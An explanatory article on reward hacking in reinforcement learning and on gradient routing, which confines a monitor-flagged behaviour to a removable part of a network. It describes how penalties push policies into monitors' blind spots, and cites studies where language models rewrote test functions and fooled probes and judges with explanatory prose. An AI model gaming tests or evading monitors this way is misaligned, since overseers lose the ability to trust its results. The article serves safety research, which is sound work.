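# Confining a hard-to-check behaviour to a removable part of a model during reinforcement learning

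## Why does penalising the misbehaviour we catch teach the misbehaviour we miss?

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule scores a model's outputs or actions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule rarely captures everything the designers want, so the model can raise its score in ways they would reject. Designers often add a second check that lowers the score when it detects such behaviour. If the check misses some forms of the behaviour, training can move the model from the forms it catches to the forms it misses. Since 2024, researchers have tried using the check instead to select which part of the network learns from each case, so that they can later switch off the part that learned the misbehaviour.

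### Learning from reward

A *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or output. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, such as a robot's path through a room or a single answer to a question. The *reward* is the number that the scoring rule gives an episode. The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the network that determine the policy's probabilities.

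Training changes the parameters a little at a time. For any episode one can compute a *gradient*, a list with one entry per parameter, which shows how a small change in that parameter would raise or lower the probability of the episode. A policy-gradient method samples episodes from the current policy and, for each of them, takes the step

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(episode)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for a small step size, π(episode) for the probability that the policy gives the episode, and ∇ log π for the gradient of that probability's logarithm. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse than average the episode turned out. The update makes episodes with a positive advantage more likely and episodes with a negative advantage less likely.

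Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, samples a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update therefore depends on how rewards compare within the group, and a reply the policy never produces has no effect on it.

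### Reward hacking and monitors

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, and so could shut off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque. They linked one source of the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair sign of how much it cleans, but if the reward depends on bleach use, the robot can earn it by pouring bleach down the drain. Language models can hack rewards too, and in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small one on programming problems where it could pass the tests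 without solving anything, by redefining the function that runs them.

A *monitor* is any check that flags some episodes as containing the unwanted behaviour. It may be a list of keywords, a human reader, a second language model, or a probe (a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity). A flag is stronger evidence of a hack than a missing flag is of honesty, because a monitor can have a *blind spot*, a form of the unwanted behaviour that it never flags.

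*Recall* is the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and it depends on which hacks are counted. It may be perfect over *detectable* hacks, which are those outside the monitor's blind spot. Recall over *all* hacks depends on how often the policy hacks in the blind spot, and training can change that.

Developers usually use a monitor in one of two ways. With a *reward penalty*, they reduce or cancel the reward for flagged episodes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an example of cancelling, in which a second model examined code submissions that had passed their tests, and any it classified as a successful hack received zero reward. With *filtering*, developers drop the flagged episodes from training, so the policy learns nothing from them.

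### The payoff of a blind spot

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built a task small enough to work through by hand. A language model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earns 1 for a correct answer. The reward is deliberately flawed because it adds h = 0.1 when the answer contains an intensifying word ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite"). Adding such a word is the hack. The monitor flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but never "indeed", which is its blind spot. Suppose every answer is correct and contains at most one of these words, and a flagged answer loses 2.

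| Answer | No monitor | Penalty of 2 | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." (honest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "A banana is actually yellow." (flagged hack) | 1.1 | −0.9 | left out |
| "A banana is indeed yellow." (unflagged hack) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The unflagged hack earns the highest reward under the penalty. A larger penalty does not change this, because it lowers only the reward for the flagged hack (the middle row). Ward and colleagues tried penalties of 2, 5 and 10 across their small tasks. At 10, the flagged hack would earn −8.9, while the unflagged hack, "indeed", would still earn 0.1 more than the honest answer.

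Training gets there through the policy-gradient update. Suppose the policy's first ten answers are six honest ones, three flagged hacks and one unflagged hack. With the penalty of 2, the mean reward is 0.44, so the advantages (before GRPO's division) are +0.56 for an honest answer, −1.34 for a flagged hack and +0.66 for the unflagged one. Flagged hacks become rarer and honest answers more common. Anyone watching the monitor would think the penalty is working, which is partly true at this stage.

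Once the flagged hacks have gone, ten answers might include nine honest ones and one unflagged "indeed" hack. The mean reward is now 1.01, so an honest answer has an advantage of −0.01 and the hack has one of +0.09. GRPO divides these by the standard deviation, 0.03, which gives about −0.3 and +3. Because of this division, it hardly matters that the bonus for hacking was only a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Honest answers are now worse than average, and each update makes them less likely.

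In general, let h be the extra reward an unflagged hack earns over an honest answer, c the penalty for a flagged hack, and p and q the shares of honest answers and flagged hacks among the policy's answers. An unflagged hack then has an advantage of h·p + c·q, and an honest answer has an advantage h lower. The penalty raises both advantages by c·q, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

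Without a monitor, "actually" and "indeed" get the same reward, so training favours neither. Penalising the hacks that the monitor catches makes their rewards differ. The policy would have learned to hack anyway, but the penalty teaches it to hack in ways the monitor misses. The designers then see that the monitor has stopped raising flags, and may conclude that the policy is honest.

Filtering leads to the same result sooner. If we drop the three flagged hacks from the first ten answers, the mean of the remaining seven is about 1.014, so the honest answers are already slightly below average and "indeed" is already above it. Filtering does carry less information about the monitor into training, because a flagged episode no longer pushes the policy away from anything. Wong and colleagues found that it stopped their model from shifting its internal activity to evade a probe. But filtering doesn't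 close a gap that the monitor had from the start. Ward and colleagues report that in their small tasks, both penalising and filtering left policies that hacked almost entirely in undetectable ways.

### When a penalty is enough

Penalties can still be useful, because an update can only reinforce what the policy produces. A hack that the detector would miss does no harm if the policy never produces it. How rare the hack must be to stay harmless depends on the amount of training. In another of Ward and colleagues' tasks, the hack is to repeat a phrase more often than the prompt asks, and the untrained model produced the unflagged form about 0.2% of the time. Each training step drew more than 500 answers, so roughly one unflagged hack appeared per step, each with an above-average reward. A form with odds of one in a billion would probably never have appeared in a run of that size.

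A penalty also works when using the blind spot loses the policy more than it gains. If the unflagged hack takes extra effort, or spoils the answer in a way that lowers the reward, hiding reduces the policy's payoff by k. The payoff is then 1 + h − k, which is below the honest payoff whenever k is larger than h. The same comparison explains why task difficulty matters. An honest attempt at a hard problem often fails and gets little reward, so a hack that always succeeds has a larger advantage. Wong and colleagues found that their model hacked less often when they trained it on easier problems.

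The commonest reason for a penalty to succeed may be that the monitor's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose a monitor flags each hack at random with probability r, and wrongly flags an honest answer with probability f. A hack is then worth 1 + h − r·c on average and an honest answer 1 − f·c, so honesty pays better whenever

h < (r − f) · c

With h = 0.1, c = 2 and no false alarms, the monitor needs to catch only a little over 5% of hacks. Wong and colleagues made a similar calculation for their programming task, using a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and wrong at random. A hack was worth 0.8 on average, compared with about 1.25 for an attempt to solve the problem. The policy can't tell in advance which hacks such a monitor will miss, so every hack risks being caught.

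So recall over all hacks, measured before training, does not show whether a monitor is good enough, because a monitor can miss nine hacks in ten at random and still work, or miss a single recognisable kind and fail completely. Ward and colleagues set up two tasks so that a reward penalty would fail, and their monitor caught about a fifth of all hacks in one and about four fifths in the other. In the first, a question task, 8% of the untrained model's answers contained a rewarded word, and 6.4% contained "indeed" and no other rewarded word, which the monitor missed. In the second, an arithmetic task with the same four rewarded words, the monitor caught "indeed" and missed the other three.

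Ward and colleagues picked tasks and monitors for which penalties produce evasive policies and did not measure how often this happens in ordinary training, which limits what one can conclude from their results.

### Monitors under training pressure

Other work from 2026 suggests that probes and language-model judges have the same problem as keyword lists with gaps. Wong and colleagues trained their model against probes and judges that had scored well beforehand, but with simple penalties from these monitors, the model still hacked in most runs. Random monitors of equal or lower accuracy did as well or better. The real monitors had systematic weaknesses, which the model found. Hacks that got past the judge more often came with explanatory prose, or with printed messages that made the rewritten tests look legitimate. More capable judges held up better, so better monitors are part of the answer.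 *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting reward hacking while a model writes code, describes the underlying difficulty as a feedback loop, in which optimisation changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect.

The same thing happens when a judge supplies the whole reward, not just a penalty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. During training, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell, because the policy learned which wrong solutions the judge would accept. To give the judge better information, they also trained the model to act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the verdict. This helped, though they had to limit the length of the critiques to keep the critic from exploiting the judge too.

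### Scalable oversight

Researchers call this family of problems *scalable oversight*. Amodei and colleagues introduced the term as one of their concrete problems, with a fairly narrow meaning. The designers know the right objective, or at least have a way to evaluate it, but evaluating it often would take too much time or money. For example, they may want to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the cleaned office for a few hours, but can routinely check only whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The term has since widened. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) applies it to techniques for supervising models whose knowledge or abilities exceed the supervisor's.

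Amodei and colleagues proposed *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* for the original problem. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes (or of the steps within them), but the designers judge its performance on all of them. These labelled episodes may be a random sample, or the agent may request the labels most useful to it. The simplest approach is to train only on the labelled episodes, which Amodei and colleagues expected to be very slow. The challenge is to learn from the unlabelled episodes as well.

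If the labelled episodes are a random sample, ignoring the rest wastes data but does not bias the policy. A blind spot is worse because the missing labels follow a pattern that the policy may be able to recognise. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) centres its version of the problem on this pattern. It notes that supervisors tend to have poorer labels on harder tasks, so a policy can learn to behave one way where oversight is good and another where it is poor. If the policy has information that its supervisors lack, there may be no reward they could write that specifies the behaviour they want.

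Cloud and colleagues therefore left the objective unchanged and used the labels to determine which parameters each episode may update. In this method, called gradient routing, the whole network still computes each output. In the banana question, "actually", which the monitor flags, and "indeed", which it misses, both keep their reward of 1.1, so the policy gains nothing by switching to "indeed". The policy will still learn to hack, because hacking earns more reward than answering honestly, but what it learns from flagged hacks is confined to a part of the network that the designers can remove afterwards. Answers with "indeed" are not flagged, so they can still change the part the designers mean to keep.

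## How can training send a behaviour to one part of a network?

Training processes each case in two passes. In the *forward pass*, the network computes an output from the input, and the training program turns that output into a *loss*, a number that training lowers. For an episode in reinforcement learning, the loss is −A · log π(episode), and lowering it gives the policy-gradient step. Gradient routing changes only the *backward pass*, in which the program works back from the loss to the parameters to find the gradient.

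### The routed derivative

The whole computation forms a graph. Each node is a quantity, such as a parameter, a neuron's output or the loss L, and an edge runs from node v to node u when v is a direct input to u. The ordinary backward pass applies the chain rule to this graph. To find how v affects the loss, for each node u that v feeds into, it multiplies u's effect on the loss by v's effect on u, then adds up the products.

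Cloud and colleagues attach a weight to each edge, which can differ from one training case to the next. Writing gᵢ(v) for the routed derivative of the loss with respect to v on case i, their definition is

gᵢ(L) = 1

gᵢ(v) = Σ wᵢ(v, u) · gᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over every node u that takes v as a direct input. The term ∂u/∂v is the ordinary derivative, which measures how much u changes when v changes slightly on case i, and wᵢ(v, u) is the weight that the user has chosen for the edge. The definition is recursive, so the program starts at the loss, where the value is 1, and uses each node's result to compute the results of the nodes before it.

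If every weight is 1, this is standard backpropagation. A weight of 0 on an edge blocks the gradient there, so no gradient reaches earlier nodes through that edge. A weight between 0 and 1 shrinks the gradient, and a negative weight reverses its sign.

One line of code is enough to do this. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given case are its *activations*. After computing them, the program replaces them with

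`mask * act + (1 - mask) * stopgrad(act)`

Here `act` is the list of activations and `mask` holds a weight for each of them. `stopgrad` returns its input unchanged, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. Since `mask` and `1 - mask` add up to 1, the line always returns `act`. But its derivative with respect to `act` is `mask`, because the second term counts as a constant. So an activation with a mask of 0 still contributes to the output, but no gradient passes back through it.

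### A network with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and its output is a + b. The output represents the strength of a behaviour, which training increases until it reaches 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(a + b − 1)², the step size is 0.5, and both parameters start at 0.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is a + b − 1, which is −1 at the start. The derivative of the output with respect to each parameter is 1, so in ordinary training each parameter has a gradient of −1 and moves up by 0.5. The output is then 1 and the loss is zero, so training stops. Each parameter now produces half of the habit, so setting b to zero would remove only half of it.

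Now suppose a monitor flags the case, and the user has given the edge from a to the output a weight of 0 for flagged cases. The output is still a + b and the error is still −1, but only b moves, to 0.5. Repeating the case moves b to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1, while a stays at 0. The model ends up with the same output as in ordinary training, but setting b to 0 now returns the output to its pre-training value of 0.

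Cloud and colleagues call this kind of training *mechanistic supervision*, meaning using data to influence a network's internals in a targeted way. Alex Turner, who supervised their work, said in a talk, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

### Separate experts

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) had already used labels to divide up a network in *DEMix Layers*. They trained language models on text from eight domains, including court opinions, medical papers and product reviews. They replaced every feedforward layer (which processes each position in the text separately) with eight *experts*, one for each domain. In each layer, only the expert matching a document's label processed that document. After training, they could remove a domain's experts to approximate a model that had never seen that domain.

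In the two-parameter model, this would mean computing ordinary cases with a alone and flagged cases with b alone. If the labels are perfect, b goes to 1 and a stays at 0, as before. But if the monitor misses a case of the same habit, the separate-experts model computes it with a, which is still 0. The error is then as large as it was at the start, and a learns the whole habit. With gradient routing, the output for that case is a + b, which is already close to 1, so a has almost nothing left to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. This example doesn't show whether it happens in real networks.

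Gradient routing thus separates the learning but shares the computation. Cloud and colleagues compared it with separate experts on a small language model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what the model had learned from stories about trees and forests. With separate experts, removing the tree expert worked only if every tree story had a label. If any labels were missing, the model predicted tree stories better after the removal than before, because the remaining expert had learned from the unlabelled tree stories and from a much larger set of other stories.

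Sharing the computation also lets parts that work on the same cases build on each other's features, whereas an expert learns only from its own share of the data. Gururangan and colleagues knew where each training document came from before the model processed it, but in reinforcement learning a monitor can flag an answer only after the model has produced it. Gradient routing can use such a late label because only the backward pass requires it. Gradient routing also needs no label once training is over, whereas a model with separate experts must still choose among them. When the domain of a text was unknown, Gururangan and colleagues had to estimate which mixture of experts to use.

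A design can also combine the two approaches. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a large core that processes every text, plus small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A virology text runs through the core and the virology module, with the other modules switched off. Training on that text always updates the virology module and updates the core with a fixed probability, one half in their main test on real data. Raising that probability makes the full model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the core.

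### Activations or parameters

In the two-parameter model, the weights sit on edges that leave a parameter, so a weight of 0 protects that parameter completely. Cloud and colleagues placed theirs on activations, which gives weaker protection. Consider a feedforward layer that first computes a set of neurons h from its input x and then computes its output y from h:

h = f(W₁x), y = W₂h

Here f is a simple nonlinear function, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters. Suppose the mask blocks the gradient at some of the neurons in h. The parameters in W₁ that feed those neurons receive no update, because their gradient would have to pass back through the neurons. The mask doesn't affect the gradient for W₂, which comes from y without passing back through the neurons. A flagged case can therefore still change what the protected neurons contribute to the output.

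In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out this gap and a further problem. Blocking the gradient at a neuron also removes that neuron's contribution to the gradients of all earlier layers, so even the parameters that are free to learn receive distorted gradients. They instead compute every gradient as usual, then set those of the protected parameters to zero just before the update. This still fits the general definition, with the weights placed on the edges that leave the parameters. In effect, it gives each parameter its own step size for each kind of case.

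Masking activations and masking parameter gradients were both tested as ways to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The model trained with masked activations finished with roughly the losses that a model trained without biology articles had reached a fifth of the way through training. Masking parameter gradients slowed learning far less, with general knowledge learned about 6% more slowly than in ordinary training.

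### What the user has to choose

Gradient routing requires choosing which cases to route, which part of the network to route them to, and what weights to use. A case can be a whole episode or document, or as little as a single token (a word or part of one). Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters.

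The chosen part needs enough capacity to hold what the model learns from the flagged cases, and the rest of the network must still work without it. Cloud and colleagues chose feedforward neurons partly because earlier research suggested that language models store facts there. They also tried attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, but removing those hurt the model's performance more on text it was supposed to handle.

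Most of their weights were 0 or 1, but not all. For the children's stories, they added 64 neurons to each of five layers to hold what the model learned about trees. The original neurons in those layers had a weight of −0.75 on the token "tree", which appears only in the stories they wanted to remove. The weight was closer to 1 for words that were also common in other stories, and "the" was not routed.

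If a in the two-parameter model has a weight of −0.75 on flagged cases, every step that raises b lowers a by three quarters as much. The output still approaches 1, but only as b approaches 4 and a approaches −3. Removing b then leaves an output of −3, so the remaining model opposes the behaviour instead of merely lacking it. Cloud and colleagues worried that a similar "tug of war", rather than a real separation, might explain why their language models did worse on tree stories after the removal. Their preliminary measurements suggested otherwise. After the removal, their model was worse than one that had never seen a tree story at predicting the tokens they had not routed, and better at predicting those they had. A tug of war over the routed tokens would produce the reverse. They still describe the learning dynamics as an open question.

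Weights can also lose much of their effect in the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so doubling all of a parameter's gradients hardly changes its updates. Ward and colleagues give flagged cases double weight in one part of their network, and they avoid this problem by basing the estimate on the gradients as they would be without routing.

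There is no theory for making these choices. Cloud and colleagues compare the task to designing a network's architecture, where people rely on intuition and small trial runs, and they list the method's sensitivity to its settings as a limitation. The method needs little extra memory or computation. In practice, all flagged cases can share one set of weights, and only a few edges need a weight other than 1. This avoids storing a separate weight for every edge and every case, which would take a lot of memory. Masking a layer then takes one multiplication per activation, which is negligible compared with the matrix multiplications the network already performs.

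### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the method on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained an *autoencoder*, in which an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers (here 32) and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. They wanted the top 16 numbers to represent the digits 0–4 and the bottom 16 to represent 5–9. For an image of a 2, the decoder used all 32 numbers, but the gradient of the reconstruction error reached the encoder only through the top 16.

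To check the split, the researchers trained a new decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the bottom half alone, without letting it influence the encoder. If information about a 2 had reached the bottom half, this decoder should have been able to use it to rebuild the digit. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on the digits 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4, where it produced nearly the same blur for every image.

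Routing did not achieve this on its own. The loss also included a heavy penalty on the size of the 32 numbers (an *L1 penalty*, which adds up their absolute values) and a penalty on correlations between the two halves. Cloud and colleagues varied these ingredients, and measured the bottom-half decoder's error each time:

| How they trained the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
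| Routing, both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, size penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate main decoder for each group of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| No routing, no penalties, trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No routing, size penalty, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

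Keeping the digits 0–4 from updating the bottom half is not enough to keep information about them out of it. An autoencoder trained only on 5–9, without penalties, still produced a code with enough information to rebuild 0–4 as well as the digits it had trained on. Handwritten digits share strokes and curves, so an encoder that learns to describe an 8 can also describe a 3.

Routing did not apply to the size penalty, so on an image of a 2 the penalty still pushed all 32 numbers towards zero. The reconstruction error counteracted this in the top half, because the decoder needed those numbers. Nothing counteracted it in the bottom half, so the encoder learned to output values near zero there for the lower digits. Without routing, the same penalties had the same effect on both groups of digits and produced no split.

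Routing produced a single network that could rebuild all ten digits while keeping the two groups apart. Leaving out the lower digits and adding a size penalty gave almost as good a separation (last row of the table), but that autoencoder handles only half the digits.

Cloud and colleagues also tried a version closer to training with an imperfect monitor, in which the digits 0–4 could update both halves, much as an unflagged hack can update the whole policy. They still got a partial split, with errors of 0.23 on 0–4 and 0.13 on 5–9, but only after making the size penalty on the bottom half almost seven times as heavy. Most other ways of dividing the digits gave similar numbers but less striking pictures. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they separated one half of the classes from the other, but the classifier became noticeably less accurate. A brief check suggested that the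 routing caused the loss of accuracy, not the penalty.

The digit experiment is a harder test than removing reward hacking requires, because the bottom half passes only if a newly trained decoder can find no information about the lower digits in it. A policy that has stopped adding "actually" to its answers may still contain information about the word and when people use it. Cloud and colleagues speculate that such a tendency is easier to confine than the knowledge behind it, though once it is removed, the rest of the network has to handle situations that it did not handle alone during training.

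## What did the first reinforcement-learning experiment show?

In October 2024, Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They put an agent on a small board with one wanted and one unwanted square, and rewarded it equally for reaching either. They then tried to remove its habit of going to the unwanted square, although they had rarely been able to tell which square it had reached.

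### The board and its labels

The board is a 5 × 5 grid. At the start of each episode, a program places the agent, a Diamond and a Ghost at random. The agent moves one square at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches the Diamond or the Ghost, or after 256 steps. The designers want the agent to reach the Diamond. The true reward is +1 for the Diamond, −1 for the Ghost and 0 for reaching neither, and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.97, so shorter routes to the Diamond earn more reward.

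The overseers only sometimes learn which square the agent reached. The Diamond and the Ghost each independently have oversight with probability p. If the agent ends on a square with oversight, the overseers receive a full label, "reached Diamond" or "reached Ghost". Otherwise, the label is only "reached something". Cloud and colleagues compare this to checking a mathematics answer, where it is easy to check the result but harder to check the reasoning.

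The agent sees more than its overseers. Its input shows where the Diamond and the Ghost are, with a flag for whether each has oversight. These flags represent the uneven labels of real tasks. The Ghost's flag plays the same role as the choice between "actually" and "indeed" in the banana question, because the policy can use it to tell when the unwanted behaviour will go unnoticed. Neither square has oversight on 81% of boards when p is 10%, and on 98% when p is 1%.

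### Two experts and a gate

The policy has two small networks, a Diamond expert D and a Ghost expert G, which both read the whole board and each output 256 numbers. A third network, the *gate*, reads the same board and outputs a number Γ between 0 and 1. The policy mixes the two experts' outputs in that proportion:

Γ · D + (1 − Γ) · G

A final layer turns the mixture into probabilities for the four moves. Ward and colleagues report that the whole model has 273,000 parameters.

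In training, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching either square. The full labels do not affect this reward, so the agent gains nothing by treating a Ghost with oversight differently from one without. The shorter route always gives a higher return, so the complete policy learns to go to the closer square.

The labels affect only which parts learn. If an episode is labelled "reached Diamond", the program blocks the gradient of the policy loss at the Ghost expert and the gate, so within the mixture only the Diamond expert learns from the reward. A "reached Ghost" label does the reverse. Without a full label, the gradient reaches both experts and the gate. The final layer learns from every episode, whatever its label.

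Since a labelled episode's reward does not train the gate, Cloud and colleagues added a separate *gate loss*. At each step of a labelled episode, this loss is minus the logarithm of the share the gate gives to the correct expert. That share is Γ for the Diamond expert in a Diamond episode and 1 − Γ for the Ghost expert in a Ghost episode. The loss is about 0.1 when that share is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. (The printed formula omits the minus signs, without which training would push the gate towards the wrong expert.) The gate loss has a fairly small weight of 0.01 in the total loss.

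The gate also affects how much each expert learns from unlabelled episodes. In the mixing formula, the Diamond expert's gradient is multiplied by Γ and the Ghost expert's by 1 − Γ. Suppose the agent walks to a Ghost in an unlabelled episode, and the gate has learned to set Γ to 0.1 on similar boards. The Ghost expert's gradient then gets nine times the weight of the Diamond expert's, even though the program was never told that the episode ended at the Ghost. If the gate is still at 0.5, both experts learn equally from the episode.

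The appendix lists the training method as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that uses the update described earlier, with a second network predicting the expected reward. The main text lists PPO, a more elaborate method, but Ward and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, also list REINFORCE. A run lasted 20,000 training steps on 512 boards at once, or about 328 million moves.

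After training, the researchers removed the Ghost expert by setting Γ to 1 on every board. The agent then chose all its moves using only the Diamond expert and the final layer, even on boards where the gate would have switched to the Ghost expert. They did not train the agent further.

### The other ways of training

Cloud and colleagues compared routing with three policies that learned to avoid the Ghost through the reward. Each had a single expert and no gate, which made it the same kind of network as the routed policy after removal. The rewards were as follows:

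| Where the episode ends | Routing | Naive | Data filtering | Oracle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, with oversight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond, without oversight | 1 | 1 | left out | 1 |
| Ghost, with oversight | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ghost, without oversight | 1 | 1 | left out | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Naive* training uses another form of the reward penalty from the banana question. The overseers punish every visit to the Ghost that they can identify and reward every other arrival. If neither square has oversight, and the Diamond is five steps away and the Ghost two, the Diamond is worth 0.86 after discounting and the Ghost 0.94. If the Ghost does have oversight, going there is worth −0.94, so the Diamond is the better choice. The naive policy learned almost exactly the behaviour that maximises this reward, going to the Ghost whenever the Ghost was closer and had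 no oversight.

On a board this size, the Ghost and the Diamond are each closer about 42% of the time, and they are equally close the rest of the time. At low levels of oversight, the naive policy's visits to the Ghost therefore cancel out most of what it earns at the Diamond.

*Data filtering* leaves out every episode that ends in "reached something". On a board where neither square has oversight, this removes every successful episode, leaving only those in which the agent wandered until time ran out. The policy therefore gets no direct evidence about which square to choose on these boards and has to apply what it learned on boards with flags. Below 40% oversight, it failed to learn to take the shortest path to the Diamond on every board, and the learning curves at 10% show that more training did not help. Cloud and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect data filtering to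 succeed, because the remaining episodes are not a random sample.

*Oracle filtering* does use a random sample. It keeps a share p of all episodes and gives the overseers the true ending of each, whether or not it is flagged. This breaks the rules of the problem by assuming that overseers can examine any episode they choose. With enough training, the agent learned to go to the Diamond on all boards. The method is therefore a useful measure of what the same number of labels could achieve if the agent could not predict where they would be.

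### Results

Cloud and colleagues tested the policies on 100 random boards of the kind where the naive policy does worst, in which the Ghost is closer than the Diamond and has no oversight. With its Ghost expert removed, the routed policy trained with 4% oversight reached the Diamond on 70% of these boards. They also report that policies trained with 1% oversight could still be steered this way.

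When only 4% of arrivals had a full label, the other 96% could update both experts. Unlabelled visits to the Ghost could therefore have taught the Diamond expert to go there too, but they mostly did not.

According to the main text, routing at 4% did about as well as a baseline that trained on a random 20% of episodes with full labels, so it would need a fifth as many labels. It is not entirely clear which baseline this was, because the main text calls it data filtering but describes what the appendix calls oracle filtering. The appendix also says that oracle filtering does not appear in the main text.

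The comparison is clearer at 10% oversight, where oracle filtering needed three to four times as many training steps to match routing's early performance. Routing learns from every episode, while oracle filtering learns from only a tenth of them, so this advantage matters most when labels are scarce and unlabelled episodes are easy to collect. With enough training, though, oracle filtering overtook routing and finished with a true reward about 0.2 higher per episode.

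Cloud and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent's failure to go around the Ghost. With the Ghost expert removed, the agent almost never headed for the Ghost, but it walked into the Ghost if the Ghost was on the shortest path to the Diamond.

A rough calculation suggests this explains nearly all of the difference. Two random squares on the board are 3⅓ steps apart on average, so a shortest path to the Diamond passes through an average of 2⅓ other squares. The Ghost is equally likely to be on any of the 23 remaining squares, so it blocks a given path on about 10% of boards. Each collision changes the reward from nearly +1 to nearly −1. After discounting, ignoring the Ghost lowers an agent's average reward by about 0.18 per episode.

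The same count makes the 70% figure look better. On boards where the Ghost is closer than the Diamond, it blocks a given shortest path about 24% of the time, so an agent that always headed for the Diamond and ignored the Ghost would reach the Diamond on about 76% of them. Most of the routed policy's failures could therefore be accidental collisions with the Ghost rather than attempts to reach it.

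The policy had no reason to learn to walk around the Ghost, because every arrival there had earned it a reward of 1. Removing the Ghost expert took away the habit of seeking the Ghost but didn't teach the policy to avoid it. The policies trained with oracle filtering had lost reward at the Ghost, so they had learned to go around it. For some kinds of misbehaviour, indifference is enough. A language model with no inclination to rewrite its tests will not rewrite them by accident. But where a policy must actively avoid something, the designers would need another way to train it to do so.

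### Routing or gating alone

Cloud and colleagues ran two controls to find out whether the gate or the routing had separated the experts, and found that only the combination gave stable results. When they kept the gate but stopped routing the gradients, the experts did not specialise reliably. When they kept the routing but fixed Γ at 0.5, so that the policy always mixed the experts equally, the experts began to specialise early in training, but on average the difference between them faded.

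The mixing formula would lead one to expect this fading. With Γ fixed at 0.5, a labelled Ghost episode updates only the Ghost expert, but an unlabelled one updates both experts equally. At 10% oversight, nine in ten arrivals are unlabelled, and these train both experts to go to whichever square is closer. The labelled episodes train the experts to behave differently, but there are too few of them to outweigh the rest. A working gate changes this balance by sending most of the learning from an unlabelled episode to the expert already controlling the agent.

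Cloud and colleagues suggest that the gate alone failed because nothing protected the experts while the gate was still poor. Early in training, the gate may assign a board to the wrong expert, and without routing that expert learns from it. They compare routing to *teacher forcing*, a way of training models that produce sequences, in which the model receives the correct previous item instead of its own guess. A model trained this way never practises on its own mistakes and may handle them badly later. Routing avoids this problem because it does not change the forward pass, so the agent still acts on the mixture its own gate has chosen. Cloud and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

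The experiment therefore shows that routing together with a trained gate can separate two behaviours in a small network. It gives little evidence that routing alone could do this when labels are rare.

### Could a reward have specified the behaviour?

Cloud and colleagues claim that no reward function could specify the behaviour they want in this setting. The board is small enough for a reader to check the claim case by case.

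If both squares have oversight, their labels differ, so the reward can differ too. If only the Ghost has oversight, reaching it is labelled "reached Ghost" and reaching the Diamond is labelled "reached something", so penalising the first label is enough.

If only the Diamond has oversight, the naive reward fails because it gives 1 for both "reached Diamond" and "reached something". Giving 0.7 for "reached something" would work. With the Diamond five steps away and the Ghost two, for example, the Diamond would be worth 0.86 after discounting and the Ghost 0.66. The board is so small that the Diamond would be worth more from any starting position. Part of the naive baseline's failure therefore comes from the choice of reward values.

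The claim holds when neither square has oversight. Reaching either square gives the same label, "reached something", so any reward that depends on the label must be the same for both. If that reward is positive, the best policy goes to the closer square. If it is negative, the best policy avoids both. If it is zero, going to the Diamond, going to the Ghost and walking in circles are all equally good. No choice of reward makes the Diamond strictly better. When p is 10%, neither square has oversight on about four boards in five.

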